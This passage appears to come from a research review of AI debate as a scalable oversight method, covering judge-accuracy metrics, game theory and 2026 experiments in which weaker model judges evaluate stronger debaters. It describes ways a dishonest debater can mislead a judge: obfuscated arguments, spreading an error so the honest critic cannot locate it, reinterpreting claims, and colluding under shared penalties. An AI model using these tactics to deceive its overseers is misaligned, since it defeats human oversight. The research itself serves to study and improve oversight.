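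The formula from the four-answer example can be used to roughly estimate accuracy on a two-option test. The models answered about 49% of the questions correctly. If their choices reflect fixed strengths, they would score about 81% when the wrong answer is the expert's option and 71% when it is one of the generated options, a ten-point difference on the same questions without any debate.

The benchmark's analysis doesn't establish that every generated option is valid, so models may have chosen some of them because they were partly correct. *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a dataset of legal arguments from the European Court of Human Rights, tries to prevent this. It takes its wrong options from other cases and selects those most similar to the correct argument, after discarding any so similar that they might be paraphrases of it.

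Nothing prevents a debater searching for the most persuasive wrong answer from choosing one that is correct but doesn't match the answer key. The judge may then accept it for good reasons and still be marked wrong. Some of the measured drop in accuracy against worst-case distractors could therefore come from faults in the answer key.

### What to report alongside judge accuracy

Anyone reporting judge accuracy should explain how they chose the wrong answers, whose opinions or mistakes they based the choice on, and which questions they dropped, if any. Parrish and colleagues, for instance, discarded every question whose wrong options all failed their tests, so the wrong options in the remaining questions were probably more tempting than those in the original set.

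Readers also need the judge's score without debate on the same pairs of answers, because it can be well above or below the 50% expected from guessing. Kenton and colleagues provide this score. Researchers should also report whether the debate gave the judge new facts. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) criticise the unaided judge as a weak baseline in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* because it has less information.

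Even with the right baseline, the gain in percentage points depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Suppose that, in the four-answer example, debate always doubles the odds that the judge picks A.

| Wrong answer | Without debate | With debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| C | 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| D | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Debate has the same effect on the odds in each row, but the gain in accuracy is three times as large against B as against D. Equal gains in accuracy can also come from different effects on the odds. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both model judges (from 48% to 76%) and human judges (from 60% to 88%), but it multiplied the odds of being right by about 3.4 for the models and 4.9 for the humans. These figures are rough because they treat all the questions as equally hard, but they show why a report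 should give both scores and not just the difference.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with the "agent score difference". This is the log probability that the judge gives the true answer when a model argues for it, minus the log probability that the judge gives the false answer when a model argues for that one. It measures how much a model gains by being truthful, and it works for methods other than debate. It still depends on the choice of wrong answer. If the judge's probabilities match its win rates in the four-answer example, the difference is 0.41 when the wrong answer is B and 2.20 when it is D.

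A report should also state whether the debater arguing for the wrong answer could change that answer during the debate. Debates with assigned positions normally rule this out. If a debater can search for its own wrong answer, the report should state how many answers it tried and whether a single success counted as a win.

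## Letting each debater name an answer

Researchers without an answer key can let each debater choose an answer. Irving and colleagues set up the original game this way in 2018. They suggested telling the judge to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

The debaters may name the same answer, and neither has to argue for something it believes is false. Their answers can also be very long. If the question calls for a hundred-page report, each debater writes the whole report before the argument starts, then shows the judge only the passages that matter. A debater can therefore warn the judge that the other report is dangerous even though the judge hasn't seen most of it.

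Free choice makes experiments harder to control. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares debaters that chose their stance with debaters that had one assigned to them. When two models independently chose opposite stances, the researchers ran the debate twice with the same setup, because swapping sides would have made the exchange incoherent. Without the swap, it's hard to tell whether a debater won because it argued well or because it had picked the easier answer to defend.

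### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska. A judge who hears only her answer can't tell whether there is a better destination. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge now prefers Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

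The judge may change sides after every statement, so the debate shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure. After Bob's first statement, the judge may have forgotten about the passport, and after Alice's reply, the judge may not know that expedited service exists. The debate stops when one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind.

Suppose Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii. Bob should then win, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and Alice has given up defending Alaska. His win shows that Alaska isn't the best destination, but it doesn't show that Bali is.

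The same thing can happen in the example with four answers. If Alice names C, Bob can name B and win two times in three, although both answers are wrong. A developer who adopted the winning answer from each debate would sometimes adopt a wrong answer that beat a worse one. Irving and colleagues rely on training to fix this. If Alice keeps losing with C, she should learn to open with an answer that Bob can't beat.

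### Two moves for any number of answers

If the judge can correctly compare any two destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one, however many there are. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 when the judge, given question q, finds Alice's answer x at least as good as Bob's answer y, and 0 otherwise. Alice can guarantee a win only if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there exists an x such that, for all y, the judge finds x at least as good as y. Only the best destination, or one tied with it, meets this condition.

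Because Bob names a rival answer, the judge only has to compare two destinations. Without him, the formula would be ∃x H(q, x), and the judge would have to recognise the best destination just by looking at it. Bob was free to name any rival and wanted to win, so if his choice loses to Alice's answer, that is evidence that every other rival would have lost too.

The exchange about the passport adds two more moves, so the formula becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃). Each added move takes the game one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems.

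*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the same alternating form, with a fast verification procedure as the judge. In its version, the answer is already fixed and the moves are arguments about whether it is correct. The paper also argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, which the vacation argument leaves out. The formula describes perfect players, so it assumes that Bob will find a better destination whenever there is one, but Alice can win with Alaska if Bob has never heard of Bali.

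The argument also needs a judge whose preferences are consistent. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob can beat any of these answers from Alice because he hears hers before giving his own. If they answered at the same time, Bob would lose this advantage, but no single answer would be best, so each would do best to pick one of the three at random.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the results. To find the best destination by comparing pairs, the person would split the list in half, split each half again, and so on. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, so a thousand destinations need about 10 levels and a million need about 20. A debate needs two moves in either case,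 because Bob looks for the strongest rival himself. Amplification can match this if a model trained to expose wrong answers chooses the easier questions.

### Both debaters settle on the judge's favourite

Real judges make mistakes when they compare answers. The judge in the four-answer example prefers A to B, but picks B 40% of the time. Suppose both debaters know the judge's inclinations, name their answers at the same time, and care only about winning.

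If one debater names A, the other can win 40% of the time by naming B, 25% by naming C and 10% by naming D. It does better by naming A too, which gives each debater a 50% chance. A is also the best reply to B, C and D, since it's the answer the judge favours most. Both debaters therefore settle on A. If training reaches this outcome, proposal accuracy is 100%, even though the judge is far from reliable.

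However, free choice exaggerates the judge's leanings even when they favor a wrong answer. If the incorrect answer B has a strength of 13 instead of 6, it beats A 59% of the time, so both debaters settle on B and proposal accuracy falls to zero. If one debater were assigned A and the other B, the same judge would still be right 41% of the time.

The strengths in this calculation should describe the judge's inclinations after hearing the arguments. Suppose again that debate doubles the odds in favour of the correct answer. A's chance against the stronger B then rises from 41% to 58%, and the debaters go back to naming A. If B's strength were 20, doubling the odds would give A only a 47% chance, and the debaters would stay with B. Debate therefore has to make the correct answer the judge's favourite on the question at hand, but it doesn't have to make the judge reliable.

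This can fail on individual questions even when average accuracy is good. The accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges rose from 41% to 58%, passing 50%. But if most judges still preferred the false statement on a particular question after the debate, a model free to choose would learn to defend that statement.

Even when the judge favours the right answer, a small preference provides only a weak training signal. If A had a strength of 9 and B had 8.5, switching from B to A would raise a debater's chance of winning by only 1.4 percentage points. Distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take about 5,000 debates.

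### A test with freely chosen answers

*Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) tests this reduction with current language models. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's debates, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's, so the judge was always weaker than the debaters.

The models worked on a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests. They also worked on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

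Each debater first wrote its own solution. The debaters then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge could accept both solutions, just one, or neither. Elasky and Nakasako compared seven formats.

| Format | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Two-proposer debate | Two solutions and a debate between the models that wrote them |
| Two-proposer consultancy | Two solutions, each with its author's case but no interaction |
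| Two proposers, no speeches | Two solutions |
| Single-proposer debate | One solution and an exchange between its author and a critic |
| Single-proposer consultancy | One solution and its author's case |
| Single proposer, no speeches | One solution |
| Direct answer | Only the question |

The study compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, covering every combination of two datasets, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and two ways of producing speeches. Debate gave less accurate verdicts in 11 conditions, tied in four, and gave more accurate verdicts in one, which had a single proposer. In the eight conditions with two proposers, debate was significantly worse in six and not significantly different in two.

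In nearly every condition, judges were at least as accurate when they saw only the solutions as when they also saw speeches. Seeing a stronger model's solutions helped the judges, but the arguments about those solutions didn't make their verdicts more accurate.

The worst results came from the coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers.

| | No speeches | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions that the judge accepted | 30% | 39% | 90% |
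| Verdict accuracy when both solutions were wrong | – | 62% | 11% |
| Verdicts that differed from those without speeches | – | 4.6% | 21% |

Of the verdicts that debate changed, 76% changed for the worse. Debate therefore lowered the judge's accuracy by between 11 percentage points (if all the other changes helped) and 16 (if none did).

Overall accuracy can hide this problem when the debaters are usually right. Both GPT-5-mini debaters solved the task in 82% of the coding rounds, so a judge that accepted every solution without reading it would be right about both solutions in 82% of them, even though it would miss every mistake.

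### Why the judges accepted wrong answers

Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. The judge stays more sceptical in consultancy, where there is no such exchange.

This can't be the whole explanation. A judge that always picked exactly one winner would accept only half of the solutions when both were wrong. To accept 90% of all wrong solutions, it must often have accepted both. That fits better with another observation from Elasky and Nakasako's preliminary data, that judges seemed biased towards calling both solutions correct. Debate may have strengthened this bias by giving the judge more plausible arguments for each solution.

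Some of the accepted solutions may not have been wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published three months later, Elasky and colleagues attribute the 90% figure to faulty task descriptions and tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters' solutions returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no real file system allows.

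The February experiment used a version of the dataset that had been repaired once. Before those repairs, Elasky and Nakasako had counted 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions. A later, more thorough review of the original 1,140 tasks found 358 test bugs and 552 ambiguous descriptions, so the first round of repairs probably missed many of these problems.

Faults like these matter most in the both-wrong cases, because a broken test fails both debaters however good their code is. Suppose 5% of the tasks have tests that reject every solution, and two capable debaters both fail 10% of the time on any task. Both debaters would then have been right in nearly a third of the cases recorded as both-wrong.

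The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often debate misleads a judge. Debate still clearly made the judge much more willing to accept solutions, since the consultancy judge faced the same tests and accepted far fewer. Bad coding tests also can't explain all of debate's losses. Only four of the eight two-proposer comparisons used coding tasks, so at least two of the six significant losses came from ARC-AGI, where a solution only has to match a grid.

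We can also learn little from the experiment about debate as a training method, because Elasky and Nakasako used small models and didn't train them to debate. Irving and colleagues expect honest debaters to win once debaters have learned to exploit each other's mistakes, and an untrained debater may miss a mistake that a trained one would attack. When Elasky and Nakasako wrote the post, they knew of no published work using reinforcement learning to train language-model debaters with a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues have since done this.

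To get a rough idea of what training might do, Elasky and Nakasako had debaters write four versions of each speech and use the one that scored highest. On ARC-AGI, this improved accuracy under debate by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points for the GPT-5 models and by 0.4 to 6.8 points for the Qwen models. Accuracy under consultancy barely improved and sometimes fell.

This is encouraging for debate in general, but less so for debates between two proposed answers. Elasky and Nakasako made eight comparisons to test whether the extra speeches helped debate more than consultancy, and the four significant results all came from formats with a single proposer. Choosing a better speech also can't make a wrong solution right, whereas training might teach a model to write better solutions.

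### Letting the judge say "neither"

A verdict of "neither" lets the judge be right when both answers are wrong. The 62% accuracy under consultancy suggests that a weak judge can make some use of this option, but the judge in the debates seldom used it.

When both debaters name wrong answers during training, the judge still has to pick one, so training rewards the more persuasive answer. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* listed this among the unsolved problems of debate, since the judge's choice should still steer the model towards better answers.

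The outcome depends partly on whether the model ever proposes the correct answer. Suppose it names the correct answer, A, 10% of the time and B and C 45% of the time each, and two copies of it debate before the judge from the original example. A will win 66% of its debates, B 57% and C 40%. Training will at first make A and B more common and C less common, and later A will displace B. If the model never names A, B will take over, because the game can reward only answers that a debater gives.

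A "neither" verdict could instead lower the reward of both debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe such a scheme, which they hope to use to train a proposer and a critic. When the two disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing if they are right.

A shared penalty gives up the zero-sum payoffs of the original game. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but worried that the two could then collude by telling lies that fit together. The shared penalty carries a similar risk, because debaters who have committed to the same wrong answer both do better if the judge never notices.

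Debaters can also tell the judge that the question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this claim, but only if the debater can defend it. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska cancels out.

If judges accept such claims of ignorance too easily, debaters will make them about every question and the debates will be useless. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice the opposite problem, where a debater claims to know the answer and its opponent can't prove that it should have admitted ignorance.

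### When both debaters give the same answer

In the earlier calculation, both debaters end up naming A, but debaters can converge like this without training. In 2026 experiments, models that could choose their own answers often presented essentially the same solution. They then agreed with each other, if the rules let them, or argued about details that had little to do with the question.

Two copies of one model can be expected to get many of the same questions right and wrong. Elasky and Nakasako report that GPT-5-mini debaters were correct in 44% to 48% of ARC-AGI rounds, and that both were correct in 44%. If the first range is each debater's own accuracy, the two were almost always right or wrong together. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been right in only about a fifth of rounds. The same figures imply that both were wrong in roughly half of the rounds, so the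 second debater rarely supplied a correct answer that the first had missed.

When both debaters name the same answer, the model can't learn from the debate which answer to give. One debater wins and the other loses, so the rewards for their shared answer cancel out, and training can only affect how the model argues. If a model names A 80% of the time, B 10%, and C and D 5% each, two copies of it will give different answers in only about 35% of debates. This share shrinks as the model becomes more consistent, whether the answer it is settling on is right or wrong.

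Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, instead start each debate from a disagreement between two expert models. Each expert argues only for an answer it believes, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Across six tasks, this did better than relying on a single expert. But a debate that starts from a disagreement can't catch a mistake that both experts make, and the ARC-AGI figures suggest that such mistakes are common when the experts are copies of the same model.

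Different answers don't guarantee a real debate either. Elasky and colleagues gave up on the two-proposer format after realising that debaters have no reason to engage with each other if the judge assesses each one only on its own final answer, because exposing a rival's mistake doesn't change a debater's reward. They had more success after replacing the second proposer with a critic whose only task was to assess the first proposer's solution.

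## Debating one answer against anything else

One debater can defend the claim "this answer is correct" while the other, the critic, denies it, so the judge decides a yes-or-no question about a single candidate answer. The critic doesn't need an answer of its own. In the example with four answers, it can win against B without knowing that A is correct.

The judge therefore never has to pick between two wrong answers, as can happen when each debater proposes its own answer. However, a verdict of "no" rules out only one answer, and the developer still has to find another.

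### Three ways to deny an answer

Suppose a model writes a program to find the shortest route between any two towns on a map. A critic could claim that the program contains an error, that a better program exists, or that nobody has shown that it works.

| Denial | What the critic must produce | Verdict if neither side proves anything | What the critic's win establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It contains an error" | A specific error that the judge can check | The answer stands | The answer is wrong |
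| "A better answer exists" | The better answer | The answer stands | The answer isn't the best |
| "It has not been shown" | A gap in the proposer's case | The answer falls | The proposer's case is incomplete |

The critic can prove an error by naming two towns for which the program returns a route that isn't the shortest, and the judge only has to check that case. To prove that a better program exists, the critic has to present one, and the judge has to compare the two. If the critic only has to argue that nobody has shown the program works, it can point out that the proposer never tested one-way streets, and it could win even if the program handles them perfectly.

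The first two denials fit the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) from Irving and colleagues. In the vacation example, Bob's reply y was a rival destination, but y can also be an error he alleges in Alice's answer x.

### Why "correct" suits code and "best" needs a rival

Whether a program is correct doesn't depend on what other programs exist, even if some are faster. One failing input is enough to prove it incorrect. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates about code, they told the debaters to argue only about whether a program gives the right output, not about its speed or memory use. Similarly, one invalid step makes a proof invalid, even if the theorem is true.

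Pointing out a flaw does much less to refute the claim that an answer is the best one. Alaska may be cold in February and still be better than every other destination. Bob has to name a rival such as Bali, because the judge couldn't check a bare claim that somewhere better exists.

Asking whether an answer is correct also works badly for long answers. If each page of a hundred-page report has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the whole report has no mistakes only 37% of the time. A critic who only has to find one mistake would defeat most good reports, so the judge needs a more lenient question, such as whether the report contains a mistake that changes its conclusions.

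Even in mathematics, a proposer can give a correct answer without proving it. In trial debates that Elasky and colleagues ran on problems with a single final answer, one proposer gave the right number but assumed, without proof, that the best sequence was a straight line. The critic accepted that step. If it had objected, it should have won for calling the argument incomplete but lost for calling the answer wrong. In another trial, the proposer gave a wrong total of 300 sweets, and the critic endorsed it after checking the arithmetic but not the proposer's interpretation of the problem.

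### Who bears the burden of proof

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments from late 2019 in which people at OpenAI debated physics puzzles. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a worse one. The goal was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The researchers put the burden of proof on the critic, so an argument stands if the other debater can't show a flaw in it.

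A dishonest debater can exploit this with an argument too big or confusing for anyone to check. The researcher Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate on a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that without friction the two had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly confident that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

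The same problem arises when the question is whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. An honest debater might have good reason to believe that such a string exists without knowing which one it is. Its opponent divides all the strings into two groups and claims that neither group contains such a string. The honest debater knows that the claim is false for one of the groups but has to guess which to challenge. If the opponent keeps dividing the chosen group, the honest debater has to guess again each time. If only one string has the property, the honest debater will guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million debates.

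Putting the burden of proof on the proposer would solve this, since the honest debater could say that its opponent hadn't proved the claim. But it would create the opposite problem, because a proposer can rarely prove that a program works on every possible input. The critic could always mention an untested input, and the judge would reject correct programs along with faulty ones.

Barnes and colleagues also tried a less absolute standard, in which the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. An objection can then succeed without proving the whole claim false, although a critic might also win with a true but trivial correction.

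Judges still need a rule for debates that end before anyone proves anything. Replying to abramdemski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano suggested that a judge with no debating time left should go with their best guess. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that any objection a debater had conceded was probably valid, but they doubted that this was quite right. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, so many objections will be weak.

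They also worried about having one side only attack. Dishonest debaters often framed the problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking that framing than when they presented their own explanation. The researchers therefore had each side both build its own argument and attack the other's, which loses some of the simplicity of having one side just deny the other's answer.

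### A judge who weighs all the rivals together

Suppose the critic in the four-answer example argues that the answer is "anything but A". If the judge adds up the appeal of the three rivals, A wins only about 47% of the time, the same as when the judge chooses from the full list. The judge would reject the correct answer more often than not, even though it prefers A to each rival.

The appeals of B, C and D might not combine. If the critic must argue for one specific rival, A's chance goes back to 60% or more, and if the critic must show an actual error in A, the rivals' popularity may hardly matter. The 47% figure applies to a critic that can draw on every doubt at once, much like the liar in the MNIST game without precommitment.

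The same judge accepts B 32% of the time, C 16% and D 5%. Asking about each answer separately would therefore most often produce four rejections and leave the question unanswered. The judge would still be 74% accurate, averaged over the four claims, but a judge that rejected everything would score 75%, because three of the four answers are wrong.

### Halving a numerical range

An open question can also become a series of yes-or-no questions that don't mention any particular answer. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, the first debate can be about whether it is above 500, and the second about whether it is above 250 or above 750, depending on the first result. Each debate halves the remaining range, so ten debates are enough for 1,000 numbers and twenty for a million.

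All ten verdicts have to be right to get the number right. If the judge is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, that will happen only 35% of the time. To get the number right 95% of the time, the judge would need to be right 99.5% of the time in each debate. Holding each debate three times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 35% to 75%, but only if the judge doesn't keep falling for the same bad argument.

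Some questions are harder than others. If the true number is 12, the judge should easily see that it isn't above 500, but if it is 499, the first debate is as hard as the last. And if the judge gets the first debate wrong, every later debate will be about the wrong half of the range.

In the prime-counting debate, Alice instead states a total first, and the debaters then divide the range in which she counted. Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to a long simulation, which the debaters divide until their disagreement is about a single step. This version works only if the simulation has no random steps.

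It also depends on Bob knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. A dishonest debater overstates the total slightly and splits the excess evenly between the two halves of the range, then does the same within each half. Both debaters know that the total is wrong, but the honest one can't tell which half to challenge. Suppose the total is 8 too high and the excess is spread over 8 of the range's 1,024 small pieces. A critic choosing halves at random will reach one of those 8 pieces less than 1% of the time. In the other debates, the judge checks a correct count and wrongly accepts the total.

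### Asking for the answer bit by bit

A computer stores both text and numbers as strings of bits, each 0 or 1, so the debaters could argue about any answer one bit at a time. But a hundred-page report, with about 2,000 characters per page and eight bits per character, would need 1.6 million debates.

Debating each letter separately can also fail when a question has more than one good answer. If Bali and Oslo are equally good destinations, the debates could take the first letter from Bali and the rest from Oslo, giving "Bslo". To prevent this, each question would have to include the verdicts so far, as in "If the destination starts with B, is the second letter A?" But a judge can't form an opinion about the second letter without thinking about the destinations themselves, so the debaters would end up arguing about whole answers anyway.

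Splitting a question into several debates doesn't make the judge more accurate either. In the example with four answers, the first debate could ask whether the answer is one of A and B, and the second could ask which of the two it is. If a pair's appeal is the sum of its answers' appeal, the judge gets the first question right 15/19 of the time and the second 9/15 of the time. The chance of reaching A is then 9/19, the same 47% as before.

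Barnes and colleagues found a better use for single bits, which is to locate an error in a long computation. Suppose a debater makes a false claim about the result of a computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. The honest debater can work out the halfway state that a correct first half would produce, and the one that the second half would have to start from to reach the claimed result. These states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks its opponent for the value of that bit and learns which half to challenge.

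After the first round, the debaters are arguing about a stretch of the computation whose start and end states the judge knows only from vague descriptions. The dishonest debater can reinterpret those states to suit each new challenge. The proposed fix is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate and shows the judge any contradiction.

In one small example, a dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. It supports this by saying that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the statement is true but the debater has counted 5 twice; otherwise the statement is false. Cross-examination forces the debater to choose one meaning before it knows which part of its argument the opponent will attack. In theory, this lets debate settle questions in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and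 that researchers believe is larger. However, Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

### A question that refers to its own answer

A reader discussing Barnes and colleagues' writeup passed on a suggestion that seems to avoid this repetition. The person asks, "Should I eat whatever the debater thinks I should eat for dinner?" One yes-or-no debate then covers every possible dinner.

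But a "yes" doesn't tell the person what to cook. Someone still has to ask the debater which dinner it has in mind, and if the debater hasn't written that down beforehand, it can change its answer after seeing the objections. The critic also can't criticize a dinner the debater hasn't named.

The question's meaning is also a problem, because under the cross-examination rules a question means whatever its writer would have said it meant at the time. If asked whether the question is really "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", the writer wouldn't know. Someone replying in the same discussion suggested a conditional version, in which the writer only has to agree that *if* the debater recommends potatoes, the question amounts to whether to eat potatoes. This should work when the question refers to one debater's opinion, but the person who suggested it was less confident about using it for the question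 that starts the debate.

These problems disappear if the debater writes down its recommendation before the argument starts. The two sides then have an ordinary debate about whether that recommendation is right.

### The May 2026 experiment

Elasky and colleagues tested this kind of debate after giving up on debates between two proposers. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. They then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic can't change its position once the debate starts. The researchers compared this with consultancy by the proposer alone.

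The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden text. The researchers reused the same solutions across formats wherever they could, so that differences in verdicts would come from what the judge read.

They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with improved automatic tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles used in the February experiment. The instructions for code put most of the burden of proof on the critic. To reject a program, the judge needed a specific input and a step-by-step account of how the program gets it wrong. It could accept a program after checking a single non-trivial example, and it was told to accept when in doubt.

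The main measure was macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well just by giving the more common verdict. For the "correct" verdicts, precision is the share that are right, and recall is the share of all correct solutions that the judge accepts. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the "incorrect" verdicts gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

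The table shows the results for the five pairings. Gains are in macro-F1 points on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns give the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's openly downloadable models.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy | Wrong and accepted, consultancy | Wrong and accepted, debate |
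|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% | 14.9% |

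Debate helped three pairings and made no clear difference to the other two, though a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points in those two could have gone undetected. The larger Qwen pairing gained 14.0 points, but only 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. Including that result, the gains in the three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

In the three pairings that improved, endorsements of wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while rejections of correct ones barely changed. This matters for training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake. But the judges still accepted many wrong solutions. The Opus proposer was wrong on about 40% of the puzzles, so the share of its wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell from roughly 70% to just under half.

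One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose branches added up to a given total. Without the critic, the judge reran the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the program's minimum total was too low. The judge then worked out that a tree with three nodes needs a total of at least 5, tried a total of 3, and saw that the program wrongly treated 3 as possible.

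### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just repeat them.

Debate can fail to help even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debaters in all five pairings solved 60% to 74% of the problems but scored 76% to 91% as checkers. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better a checker than the judge.

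The best evidence for the first condition is a rerun that changed only the judge, because comparisons between pairings involve many differences at once. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but barely changed under debate (0.833 and 0.837). Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without help.

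To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. In the three pairings that improved, judges did some checking of their own for 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate dropped from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person verified these reviews, so the large drops are more reliable than the exact percentages.

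In one debate, the gpt-oss critic met its burden of proof by pointing out that a program failed when its input was zero. Without looking at the evidence, the judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Even a judge that seems to check the critic may mostly be following it. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critics'. In a June 2026 update, the researchers reported that the larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers concluded that much of the time the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking it.

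That is dangerous if critics invent errors. They rejected correct solutions in about 1% to 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. Inventing an error is easier in code, where a critic can describe a plausible series of steps that the program never takes, and the judge doesn't run the program. In one case, the critic left out a line that updated a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

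Judges also invented errors. After the proposer and critic both correctly endorsed a program, one judge rejected it for a bug that a line in the program already prevented. The researchers suspected that telling the judge to find a failing input encouraged this, so they removed four instructions about scepticism and proof. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge improved by about 8 points under consultancy and hardly changed under debate. With gpt-oss, scores fell in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form. Because all four instructions changed together, these tests can't isolate the effect of the burden of proof.

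### One critique is nearly enough

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that improved, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding only that statement to the solution raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 18.5 points. With the Opus models, each puzzle cost about $0.76 with only that statement and $1.55 with a full debate, not counting writing the solution.

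More arguing doesn't explain the gain. Adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't significantly improve on a single consultant in the larger Qwen pairing, and it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the smaller one. The later speeches might still be useful for training proposers, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so the comparison can't show whether either is enough alone, or whether both reflect more capable models. The critic and judge always came from the same company, so they may share blind spots.

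The June update added mathematics problems. On these, gpt-oss was 5.0 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though it had gained nothing on code. But its judge did just as well when it saw only the solution (a macro-F1 of 0.750) as after a full debate (0.746). The critic therefore added nothing, and the gain came from avoiding the harm done by one-sided advocacy.

### Is it still debate if the critic can agree?

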